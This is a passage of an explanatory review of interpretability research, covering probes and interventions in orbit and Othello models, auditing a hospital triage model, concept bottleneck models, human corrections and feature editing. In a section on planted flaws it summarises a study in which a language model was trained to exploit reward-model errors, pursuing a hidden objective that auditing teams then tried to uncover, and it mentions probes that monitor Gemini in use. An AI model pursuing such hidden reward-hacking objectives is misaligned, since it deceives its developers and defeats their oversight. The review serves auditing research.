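They then trained new transformers on plain coordinates with added noise and varied how many past positions each could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. Each kind corresponds to a human account of the same motion, but the Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions.

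The Newtonian result is the nearest that any of these orbit studies comes to confirming Newton's account, but it rests on probes alone, and a simple calculation weakens it. Over a short time step Δt, the force per unit of mass is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt².

Acceleration can be estimated from three consecutive positions by adding the first and third, subtracting twice the second, and dividing by the square of the time step. For a circular orbit of radius 1 and the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, this gives a magnitude of 0.997, where the true value is 1. If one layer holds both input positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe can therefore recover the direction and size of the pull along each axis, however the model made the prediction. The overall strength of the force is not a linear combination of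 the positions, so recovering it is stronger evidence that the model represents the force. Intervening on the force variable would be a better test. If the variable were doubled, the next position should shift as Newton's law requires.

In one run of a predictive model, *JEPA-Anything* (2026) also found internal frequencies that fall with orbit size almost exactly as Kepler's third law requires, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991 instead of −1.5. But real orbits obey this law, so any model that reproduces their frequencies will show the same pattern. The match confirms that the frequencies are right but doesn't show how the model computes them.

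*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of supplying physical quantities during training. A transformer that predicts planetary positions made better forecasts when it was also trained to output angular momentum, even though it doesn't use that output to generate positions. However, better estimates of a physical quantity did not always lead to better long forecasts.

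In a separate experiment, two models received images of a swinging pendulum, with the same labels for its position and velocity. One predicted the next image features step by step. The other advanced the motion with equations derived from a learned energy function, for which it also received acceleration labels. Over 400 steps, the typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians for the first model and 0.22 for the second. Here, the way the model computed the next state made a large difference, even though both models had learned the same two concepts.

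### What Othello looks like under the same test

Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. They gave boards random labels of 0 or 1, trained a model on 100 examples and checked whether it treated different boards differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. When they trained Mamba, another kind of sequence model, to output the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They concluded that such models often recover just enough of the board to determine which moves are legal next.

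This is compatible with probes reading the board almost perfectly, because a probe tests whether the information is available, while Vafa and colleagues test whether the model relies on it when it learns something new from a few examples. They also found evidence that this information helps with new tasks. When they trained transformers to identify which colour had more discs, one first trained to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

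### How far the cases generalise

Researchers favour Othello and planetary motion because they know the rules exactly and can check every answer, which is true of few tasks that people give to language models. Many of the Othello findings also come from one network design trained on one kind of data, so there are fewer independent cases than findings. The arithmetic studies used mid-sized or older models. Nikankin and colleagues located the important components using only problems that the models had solved, though they also investigated when and why the heuristics fail.

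Selection can also skew the evidence within a single study. Before his large test, Maar looked at two random cases in which a disc flipped, and in both a single neuron with the expected connections was responsible. The general rule still failed in the large test. Had he reported only those two cases, readers would have had convincing evidence that the rule held.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful intervention establishes an effect only on the inputs tested, and that the same change may not work on others. To estimate how common each pattern is, researchers would have to draw tasks and models from a defined population, fix their criteria in advance and publish failures as well as successes. The 913 neurons out of 2,048 are a modest example of such a count, covering one layer of one network.

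## Auditing: what each kind of match allows an inspector to conclude

Researchers who study Othello or planetary motion can compare a network with rules they already know, but an auditor usually starts from a worry about a particular model. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients get an early heart scan, and an auditor wants to know what part a patient's sex plays in the decision. How much she has to learn about the model's internal workings depends on exactly what she asks.

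The inspector can answer some questions without looking inside the model. She can find out whether women get fewer scans than men with the same symptoms by comparing the model's decisions for the two groups. She needs at least one kind of match to answer the other questions in the table.

| Audit question | Match needed | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do women get fewer scans than men with the same symptoms? | none | decisions on comparable patients |
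| Does the model register this patient's sex? | variable-level | readings of the variable for patients whose sex is known, including unusual patients |
| Did that affect the decision? | variable-level, plus an intervention | the decision after someone changes only this variable |
| Will it affect decisions in cases not yet seen? | mechanism-level, over the range that includes those cases | the rule itself, or interventions throughout that range |
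| Is the rule lawful or medically sound? | both | checks of what the variables mean and of how the model combines them |

The auditor needs an accurate description of the model, such as "sex makes no difference below the age of 80", to predict its decisions on new patients. The model's rule could be unlawful even if she predicts every decision correctly, so she has to compare it with a prescribed rule to judge whether it is lawful. She also needs an account of how heart disease develops to judge whether the rule is medically sound.

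### Finding a concept and showing that the model uses it

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence about a model's internal workings into three levels, taken from Pearl's work on causation. Association shows that an internal state correlates with a concept or an output. Intervention shows what happens, on average, when someone changes the state. Counterfactual evidence shows what would have happened in a single case if the state had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one.

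A probe shows only an association. In one example, a probe reads a text's sentiment from layer 12 of a language model with 92% accuracy, which establishes only that the sentiment can be decoded from that layer.

The probe may have found a different concept from the intended one. Joshi and colleagues point out that a feature that matches labels for honesty could match labels for formality equally well if the two are correlated in the test examples. In the hospital, most patients who take a certain hormone may be women, so a probe for sex could be detecting the prescription instead. The auditor should test the probe on women who don't take the hormone and on men who do.

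A probe's accuracy is also weak evidence that the model uses the property it detects. Elazar and colleagues (2021), cited by Joshi and colleagues, found no correlation between how easily a probe can extract a property and how much the model's task depends on it. To learn whether sex affects the decisions, the auditor has to change the sex variable and run the model again. The average effect across many patients can mislead her about the one who complained, because the change might make a scan more likely for some patients and less likely for others.

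Joshi and colleagues argue that an intervention is not enough to support a claim about one case, because such a claim requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too strict for a network that the auditor can rerun. If she enters the same record, changes one internal value and leaves the rest of the computation alone, the result is what this network would have produced with that value, apart from differences due to random sampling.

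It is harder to know what the new value means. Suppose an inspector replaces a woman's value with the average for male patients, and the same numbers also encode body weight. The replacement then changes the encoded weight as well as the encoded sex. Without a variable-level match, the inspector can't tell which of the two changed the decision.

### Why a concept that nobody found may still be in use

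Joshi and colleagues compare searching for concepts to inspecting two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. A linear probe can likewise miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. If a concept occupies several directions in the network's activations, a probe may find only one, and deleting that direction leaves the others in place.

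Interventions can miss a concept too. Suppose the network holds two copies of the sex variable, both equal to 1 for women and 0 for men, and its later layers use the larger of the two. For a woman, setting either copy to 0 leaves the larger value at 1, so each test alone suggests that sex is irrelevant. But setting both copies to 0 makes the network treat her as a man.

A careful auditor who finds nothing therefore reports what she searched and how, for example "linear probes found no sign of sex in layers 10 to 20". She can say more if the architecture limits where the information could be. If a model's answer depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, she can check whether any of the ten reported values differs between men and women who have the same true value.

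### A sound rule over the wrong variables

Suppose the hospital's model is concept-based, and its inference layer orders a scan if the patient has chest pain and high blood pressure. The rule doesn't use the patient's sex, and cardiologists approve of it. But the encoder was trained mostly on men's records, and it registers chest pain in women only if the pain spreads to the left arm. A woman with high blood pressure whose pain stays in her chest therefore doesn't get the scan that a man with the same symptoms would get.

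An auditor who reads only the rule will conclude that the model treats men and women alike. She may be worse off than with an opaque model, because the rule looks like a complete explanation and gives her little reason to investigate further. The average accuracy of the concepts might not reveal a difference either. If 800 men and 200 women have chest pain, and the encoder detects it in all the men but only 80 of the women, it detects 88% of all cases and 40% of cases among women.

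The same mistake is possible with much older methods. Barbiero and colleagues note that people reading a linear model or decision tree assume they know what its inputs mean. For images and text, this assumption fails by default, because a pixel, for example, doesn't correspond to any concept a person would use.

If the auditor checks only the variables, she still doesn't know whether chest pain makes a scan more or less likely.

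### Prototypes that show what a concept means

Comparing concept values with labels reveals how often an encoder is wrong, but not what it responds to. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, try to make this visible for images. Their model works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network picks out parts of the image, each with everything else masked.
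2. The model compares each part with a set of prototypes, which are example pictures that it learned in training, and selects the most similar one.
3. The part takes on the concepts that belong to this prototype, such as "grey hair".
4. An inference layer computes the answer from the concepts.

An inspector can check a table that lists each prototype's picture next to its concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" in this model means "looks like one of these two pictures". If one of the pictures shows something brown, the inspector has found a mismatch and can correct it in the table.

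The design also prevents a prototype from holding information that its picture doesn't show. The model converts each prototype into a picture, encodes the picture again and uses only the new encoding. Halfway through training, it replaces each prototype with the closest real image part, so that people can recognise it. The inference layer receives only a yes or no for each concept, to avoid leakage through probabilities.

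The table doesn't show what makes two pictures similar, though. The encoder might match a face to a picture of grey hair because of the hair or because of the lighting. The model also turns similarities into probabilities much as Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototype method does, so only the differences between similarities matter. If one of two prototypes scores 2 points higher than the other, it gets a probability of 88% whether the part closely resembles both pictures or neither. The model can therefore assign a concept to an unfamiliar object based on a picture the object hardly resembles.

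Colamonaco and colleagues also guarantee that the model doesn't use masked pixels for a prediction, but this holds only for the steps after the masking. The segmentation network sees the whole image, so the masked pixels can still influence which parts it selects.

### Properties trained in and properties built in

An auditor who finds that sex made no difference for 5,000 adults under 70 can't assume the same for patients over 90. In causal inference, transportability is the question of whether an effect found in one setting holds in another. Joshi and colleagues list findings about language models that failed to transfer. Probes stopped working when the type of text changed, and edits to a model's stored facts disappeared when someone rephrased the question.

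Whether a property extends to new cases depends partly on how the model acquired it. Designers can penalise violations of the property during training, or build it into the architecture so that no setting of the weights can violate it. Barbiero and colleagues compared the two approaches on small networks with artificial data.

One test penalised a network for depending on anything other than the concept, but only at a single point in a two-dimensional input space. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the network behaved almost as well at that point as one built to depend only on the concept. Elsewhere, its answer still changed when the input moved in directions that left the concept unchanged.

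The built-in version computes its answer from the concept's value alone, so it satisfies dependence on concepts for every input. The comparison somewhat understates what training can do, because a penalty applied at many points would presumably have worked over a wider range of inputs. It would still guarantee nothing about inputs far from those points.

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that properties instilled by training hold only approximately and only on the training distribution, while properties built into the architecture hold for every input. This is right for dependence on concepts and for the form of the rule, such as linearity, but it claims too much about the meaning of concepts. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method builds concept meanings into the architecture, and the proof for their own proposal covers only pairs of training examples.

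Their proposal calculates a concept score from examples that a person has ranked, using the difference between the higher and the lower example in each pair. The proof assumes that these differences are linearly independent. That fails if someone includes all three pairs from three examples with different ranks, because

z₃ − z₁ = (z₃ − z₂) + (z₂ − z₁).

Using only neighbouring examples in the ranking can avoid this problem, but the score could still rank a new example wrongly.

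The auditor can therefore confirm from the hospital model's architecture that its answers depend only on its concepts. To find out whether the concept labelled "chest pain" corresponds to chest pain, she has to test the model on the kinds of patients the hospital treats. If she instead extracts concepts from an ordinary network after training, she may have to start again with every release, because Barbiero and colleagues warn that each new version can produce an entirely different set.

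### A concept display in a self-driving car

In a study published in *Nature* in September 2026, Kenny and colleagues tested whether a display of concepts helps people predict what a real self-driving car will do. They worked with Motional, which develops self-driving cars, and inserted CW-Net into the middle of the car's planner, a neural network that decides where the car should go next. CW-Net is the earlier of the two concept wrappers in the flight and driving measurements.

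According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, researchers trained the system on 130 million driving scenes labeled with concepts. It turns the planner's internal state into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a path, and a display shows them to the person in the driver's seat. Tomov, a senior author of the study who works at Motional, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the system's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planning algorithms.

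During one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed it, but the car still stopped. The display indicated that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

Removing the cone was an intervention that ruled out the operator's explanation. The evidence for the imaginary-vehicle explanation is weaker. Tomov says that a concept triggers any braking and that the display can show which one, but Rountree and colleagues later found in simulations that the active concepts in this wrapper design had no more influence than an even split would give them. The researchers could test the explanation directly by setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and checking whether the planner still stopped the car.

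In another test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The safety driver thought the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the display showed little activity for the cyclist concept, so the driver became more cautious. Further analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision and a separate emergency system had applied the brakes.

The published accounts differ on the cause. MIT News says the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov says the car did detect the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on this. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reconciles the two accounts by reporting that the perception system detected the cyclist but the planner wasn't set up to receive that information.

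The low reading was a good reason for caution, but it didn't prove that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, because information about the cyclist could have affected the planner's decision through another concept. The follow-up analysis resolved that question. An auditor who knew only that the car had stopped safely every time would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the planner.

The researchers also ran online studies with real driving situations from Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. One of these studies had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, according to The Rundown AI. A safety driver needs better predictions, but they don't establish either kind of match, because a display can help people predict the car's behaviour even if its concepts are only correlated with that behaviour. The planner was an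 experimental version with known gaps, so a display might reveal less about a planner with fewer faults.

### Searching for a planted flaw

The car study does not establish how many other faults the display failed to reveal. In an exercise with a planted flaw, the organisers can count failures because they know what the auditors should find.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained, and three of them discovered the objective. Their methods included analysing the training data, provoking revealing behaviour and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can try to name. The fourth team,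 which could only send the model prompts, did not discover the objective.

This shows that auditors can find a hidden objective without being told what to look for. It doesn't show that they needed the model's internal features, because the successful teams could also search the training data. We also can't estimate how often such audits would succeed from one model with one planted objective. A flaw that arises by accident may leave fewer traces in the training data than one that researchers planted.

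A named feature can be useful to an auditor before anyone has confirmed its meaning. If a feature seems to stand for flattery, she can check the model's answers for flattery. She needs a variable-level match only if she wants to rely on the feature itself, for instance to conclude that a model is not flattering anyone because the feature is inactive.

### Claims in research papers and developers' reports

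Auditors often have to rely on published findings about a model. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims, from 50 papers on models' internal workings, with the methods behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method had shown. For 12.4%, it was two levels too strong, typically because the evidence came from a probe but the claim was that the model "encodes" a concept.

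These figures are rough. Language models rated the claims, and seven of them agreed only moderately with one another. Some researchers may also write "the circuit" out of habit and mean only the one their paper describes. Reclassifying 12 such cases lowers the share to 47%. The study measures how readers could understand the claims, not whether the findings are correct.

Joshi and colleagues praise *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues, for claiming no more than its evidence supports. The paper studies probes that monitor Google's Gemini models in use. Its evidence is associational, so it reports how well the probes perform, including where they fail to generalise, and makes no claims about how Gemini computes its answers.

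Association is enough for a monitor that only flags certain conversations for review. The association has to hold for the conversations users actually have, so the developer has to keep testing it as those conversations change. To use the same probe to explain why Gemini gave a particular answer, the developer would have to intervene on what the probe reads and show that the answer changes.

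## Correction: what happens when a person changes a concept or a rule

Someone who finds a fault in a model can try to repair it by overwriting one concept value in the case at hand, retraining the concept encoder or changing the inference layer. In an ordinary network without a concept layer, they can edit or remove an internal feature. Each repair changes one part of the model and relies on other parts being right.

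| Correction | Cases it affects | What has to be right already |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite one concept value | only this one | how the inference layer uses the concept (mechanism-level match), and the other concept values |
| Retrain the encoder | all | the inference layer's rule (mechanism-level match) |
| Change the inference layer | all | the concepts (variable-level match) |
| Edit or remove an internal feature | every input that activates the feature | what the feature stands for (variable-level match), and whether the network uses it |

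### Corrections to the alarm models

In the four alarm models, the operator wants an alarm only when the pressure is low (L = 1) and the relief valve is not open (V = 0). Suppose a faulty sensor causes Model 2 to display L = 1 and V = 0 when the valve is open. The operator finds out and corrects V to 1, but the alarm wrongly stays on because the model's rule ignores V.

Model 3 has the right rule, but an accurate correction can still make its output wrong. When the pressure is low and the valve is open, it displays (0,0), and the alarm is correctly off because the two errors cancel out. If the operator notices only that the pressure is low and sets L to 1, the display changes to (1,0) and the alarm rings when it shouldn't. Setting both values to 1 would have kept the alarm off.

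The table shows how many of the four possible states each model gets right when the operator corrects the slots to their true values.

| Model | No correction | L corrected | V corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right concepts, right rule) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 (right concepts, wrong rule) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 (wrong concepts, right rule) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 (wrong concepts, wrong rule) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

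When a person corrects both slots, the model's answer changes from β(α(g)) to β(g), so the last column depends only on the rule and not on the encoder. Model 4 answered correctly in every state before a person corrected its valve reading, but made errors afterward.

The last column also shows the result of retraining the encoder until it is perfect but keeping the old inference layer. Model 3 would then have both the right concepts and the right rule, while Model 4 would be wrong in three of the four states. Changing only the inference layer leaves any wrong concepts in place. It repairs Model 2, whose concepts are right, but if Model 4 gets the operator's own rule, its alarm never sounds, because its L slot is always 0.

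In the prototype models of Colamonaco and colleagues, a person can correct the table that links example pictures (prototypes) to concepts without retraining the encoder. Each change affects every image that matches the prototype. In models trained on coloured digits with noisy labels, correcting the wrong entries raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting the prototypes with wrong entries raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%.

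### Simulated corrections

When Koh and colleagues introduced the standard concept bottleneck model in 2020, they replaced wrong concept values with the true ones from the dataset and found that the model's answers improved. Most later studies simulate corrections the same way.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a recent test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Raising the value of every concept present in an image increased accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. This corrected 41.08% of the wrong answers but made 2.67% of the right ones wrong, or about 7.5 images corrected and 2.2 made wrong per hundred. When the researchers shuffled the concept labels, accuracy was 81.08%, slightly below the starting point. The gain therefore depended on what the concepts meant, not just on raising some values.

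Corrections help less when the concepts are poor. In a synthetic robot task, *Measuring What Matters* found that correcting well-chosen concepts improved most models, but correcting concepts supplied by an automated method could make models worse. One probabilistic model learns two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". If its detector can't recognise the concept, the two vectors are nearly identical, so a correction that switches between them changes almost nothing.

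The amount of extra information in the concepts also affects how much correction helps. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises this information during training, and accuracy then rises steadily as more groups of concepts are corrected. Models with strict yes-or-no concepts also reach high accuracy after many corrections, but they start much lower and gain little from the first few.

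*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that the models that gained more from true concept values also lost more from false ones. This would be expected if their answers depend more on the concepts. The more strongly a model responds to corrections, the more important it is that the person entering them is accurate.

### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

An expert's corrections would be most useful when the model performs poorly, for instance on a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that many newer models fail to benefit from corrections in such cases. Even after they corrected every concept, a concept embedding model remained significantly less accurate on noisy bird photographs than on clean ones.

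The cause is a form of leakage. A concept embedding model represents concept i by mixing two vectors that it computes from the input x:

c_i = p_i · c_i⁺(x) + (1 − p_i) · c_i⁻(x),

where p_i is the estimated probability that the concept is present. A person who corrects the concept to "present" sets p_i to 1, which leaves c_i⁺(x). This vector still depends on the photograph, so the noise continues to affect the answer. A standard bottleneck model replaces the concept with a fixed number, and its accuracy after full correction is the same for clean and noisy images.

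The extra information also helps when the list of concepts is incomplete, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed a model, MixCEM, that uses it only when the concept prediction is confident. Each vector is the sum of a fixed part and an input-dependent part weighted by 1 − H(p_i), where H is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted probability p_i. The weight is zero at p_i = 0.5 and about 0.53 at 0.9. This design improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. However, it relies on the model being less certain about unfamiliar inputs, and a network that is confidently wrong would still use the extra information.

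Barbiero and colleagues require dependence on concepts because, without it, a person who controls the concepts doesn't control everything that affects the answer.

### Corrections made by people

Simulations assume that someone knows which concepts the model got wrong and always enters the correct values. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two studies that let people change the concepts themselves, using a slider for each one. In one study, 12 participants with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model.

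Only 14 of the 93 changes to concepts made by seven of the dermatology participants altered the model's diagnosis, and only 29 of the 243 made by Blackjack players altered its suggested move. The changes often made the concepts more accurate, but mostly didn't improve the model's answers. They made the more accurate Blackjack model's answers worse, and only the less accurate one's answers held steady or improved. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models didn't weigh the concepts as people do, which would be a failure of mechanism-level alignment.

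The study can't fully separate attempts to improve the answer from curiosity. About two-thirds of the changes in the Blackjack game were what Furby and colleagues call feature adjustments, where a player tried intermediate values or changed the same concept repeatedly. Some of these players may have moved a slider just to see what would happen.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test with 705 participants. Some classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". Others told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person saw ten items, and the model got eight of them right. The accuracy figures are for the participants' final answers.

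| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |
| Of these, items where they changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| Items where they changed nothing | 83% | 79% |
| Share of wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Share of right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |

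The difference between 88% and 79% suggests that corrections help with birds, whose features are easy to see, but not with emails, where people can disagree about what counts as time pressure. However, participants chose when to make a change and may have done so on birds they found easier to judge. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, and there the option to change concepts added at most one percentage point. About a third of the people with this option never used it, and even in the bird task participants left two-thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged.

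### Passing a correction on

When a person corrects one concept in a standard concept bottleneck model, the model's other concept predictions stay the same. Several newer designs update those predictions too, so that each correction has a larger effect.

Many methods use correlations between concepts to pass on a correction. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) learns a graph of related concepts and spreads each change to neighbouring concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also passes corrections on to other concepts, and on a bird task with an incomplete list of concepts it outperformed a concept embedding model after a few corrections. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) supports corrections that change only the answer and corrections that also change dependent concepts.

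Spreading a correction to other concepts can also make things worse. When a person corrects a concept, Colamonaco and colleagues' model can rule out every prototype that conflicts with the correction, which may change several concepts at once. This improved concept accuracy for birds, whose features are strongly correlated. For photographs of celebrities, correcting one concept at a time worked better.

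Which concepts should change depends on whether the correction is an observation or an intervention. If an engineer learns that her model has underestimated degradation, her estimate of thermal stress should probably rise too, but if she replaces the worn part, that estimate should stay the same. A causal model that treats every correction as an intervention updates only the effects of the corrected concept, even when the correction is also evidence about its causes. A correlational model updates both causes and effects, which is useful as long as the correlation holds.

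### A bottleneck arranged as a causal graph

De Felice and colleagues (2025) built the causal approach into a model they call C²BM, the causally reliable concept bottleneck model. It needs a graph with arrows from causes to effects, which experts can supply or an automated procedure can construct:

1. A language model proposes concepts relevant to the task, and a vision-language model labels the data with them.
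2. A search algorithm finds the connections that best fit the data. Data alone often can't determine the direction of an arrow, so some connections remain undirected.
3. A language model with access to relevant documents decides whether each undirected connection is causal and which way it points. It answers each question ten times, and the most frequent answer counts.

On five networks with known graphs, the result was much closer to the true graph than the standard assumption that every concept directly causes the answer. For Sachs, a network of biological signals with 17 arrows, the standard structure had 23 errors, the search algorithm alone had 17, and the full procedure had 7. For Hailfinder, a weather network with 66 arrows, 22 errors remained, and the language model did not remove any errors.

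The model then computes each concept from its direct causes. For every concept V_i that has causes in the graph,

V_i = Σ_j θ_ij · V_j,

where the sum runs over those causes. A person can see which causes contributed and by how much. But the weights θ_ij are not constants. A separate network computes them from the input, which lets the model approximate nonlinear relations.

The graph determines which concepts can affect which others, but not how. Stress could have a weight of 0.8 for one machine and −0.3 for another, so the same correction could raise the estimate of degradation in one case and lower it in the other. Because the input still influences the weights, the answer can also change while all its causes stay the same, so the model doesn't satisfy dependence on concepts. De Felice and colleagues say they don't claim to recover the true functions, and they warn that the encoder's output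 may become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

The flexible weights help accuracy. C²BM was about as accurate as an opaque network on most of the datasets. When the researchers removed some concepts from Asia, a small medical network, C²BM scored 70.8%, compared with 56.0% for a standard linear bottleneck.

De Felice and colleagues corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards and measured accuracy on everything below them. C²BM improved more with fewer corrections than the other models. Its advantage was on the intermediate concepts, since correcting a single concept improved the final answer about as much in the other models. The test always moved from causes to effects, so it didn't show whether a corrected effect should have changed the estimate of its cause.

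In another experiment, all odd digits were green in the training images, but all even digits were green in the test images. The search algorithm connected colour with oddness, and the language model removed the connection. This amounts to a change in the inference layer, and it didn't help by itself because the encoder had still learned to rely on colour. Once the researchers entered the true digit, C²BM's accuracy rose to about 90%, a larger improvement than any other model's. The practical benefit is small in this task, since anyone who knows the digit already knows whether it is odd.

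**A biased hiring rule.** De Felice and colleagues also created a fictional hiring task from photographs of celebrities. Attractiveness affects whether an applicant counts as "qualified", and qualification and having a pointy nose together determine who should get an acting role. When they fixed the value of "qualified", the effect of the attractiveness concept on the hiring decision fell to 0.0% in C²BM. In a standard linear bottleneck, where every concept connects directly to the decision, the effect rose from 12.3% to 21.9%.

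The result is zero because the graph's only path from attractiveness to hiring runs through "qualified". It doesn't show that the model would treat two applicants who differ only in looks alike, because the test changed the concept value and not the photograph. The photograph also affects the weights, so attractiveness could still influence the decision through them.

### When the graph is wrong

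De Felice and colleagues tested how C²BM copes with errors in its graph by randomly reversing, adding or removing arrows. Accuracy hardly changed. On Hailfinder, it was 74.0% with 5% of the arrows altered and 72.4% with all of them altered, a difference within the margin of error. They present this as robustness, and for plain prediction it is. But anyone who plans to make corrections also needs the graph to be right, and good accuracy is no evidence of that. De Felice and colleagues proved that the model can approximate any prediction whatever its graph.

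The experiment measured predictions, not corrections, but the effects on corrections follow from its design. If an arrow is missing, a correction doesn't reach a concept it should change. If an arrow is reversed or shouldn't exist, a true correction to one concept can make another concept's correct value wrong. Suppose the graph for heated metal has an arrow from colour to temperature instead of the other way round. Someone has painted a cold bar red, and the model predicts that it is grey and at 20 °C. Correcting the colour to red could then raise the predicted temperature, which was already right. De Felice and colleagues also treat false arrows as the more serious error, and their score for comparing graphs penalises an invented arrow four times as much as a missing one.

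Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, let the designer decide how much to trust the graph. After a correction, their model combines two estimates of the concepts a, one from the encoder and one from the graph:

P(a | x) ∝ P_encoder(a | x)^(1−α) · P_graph(a)^α.

Suppose the encoder gives a concept a probability of 90% and the graph, after the correction, gives it 20%. With α = 0.3 the combined probability is about 75%, and with α = 0.9 it is about 26%.

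On ordinary test images, C²BM performed about as well as the other models. The graph made a large difference on images turned upside down. Accuracy at recognising digits fell from over 92% to below 20%, but after one correction, C²BM's accuracy at adding the digits was 23 percentage points higher than the next best model's. On celebrity photographs, its lead was 24 points after two corrections.

The researchers generated the digit data from a causal graph they had defined, and they drew the graph for the photographs by hand. The results therefore show how much a good graph can help when the encoder fails. The researchers set α to 0.9 in these tests, which would give a bad graph just as much influence. Their error bound favours the graph only if the graph's estimate is closer to the truth than the encoder's.

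### Editing ordinary networks

In an ordinary network, a person first has to find the part she wants to change. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located facts in language models by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", restored the original activations at one place in the network and measured how much the right answer recovered. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, so they edited the weights there to change the fact.

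The edits worked, but apparently not because they targeted the layers where tracing had located the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited facts at many layers and found that each edit's success was almost unrelated to the tracing result for the same fact and layer. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. This makes sense if an edit can override a fact without changing the place where it is stored. A successful edit doesn't confirm a theory about where the fact was stored.

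A more detailed account of the mechanism may be a better guide to where to edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) targeted the components that look up facts about a subject, instead of those with the strongest effect on the output. Their edits held up better when the question was asked in a different form and when someone tried to retrain the model on the old fact.

A simpler intervention is to remove a feature, which can reduce a model's reliance on a misleading cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affected its decisions, and a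 person judged which of them concerned gender. After the gender features were switched off, the classifier identified professions much more accurately on balanced data. With some retraining, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

This repair relies mainly on a variable-level match, because the person only had to recognise what each feature stood for and didn't need to know how the network combined them. It would fail if a feature that looked like "female" also carried information about nursing, or if the network had a second copy of the gender information that she missed. Better autoencoders should reduce the first problem, but the usual measures don't reliably show which autoencoders are better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure as one of the tests in *SAEBench*, and found that improvements on standard measures often didn't carry over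 to practical tasks.

Checking that such a repair has worked still requires biographies of male nurses and female professors, the kind of data whose absence caused the problem. Testing requires far fewer of them than training does, so collecting a small test set may be feasible even where collecting a balanced training set is not.
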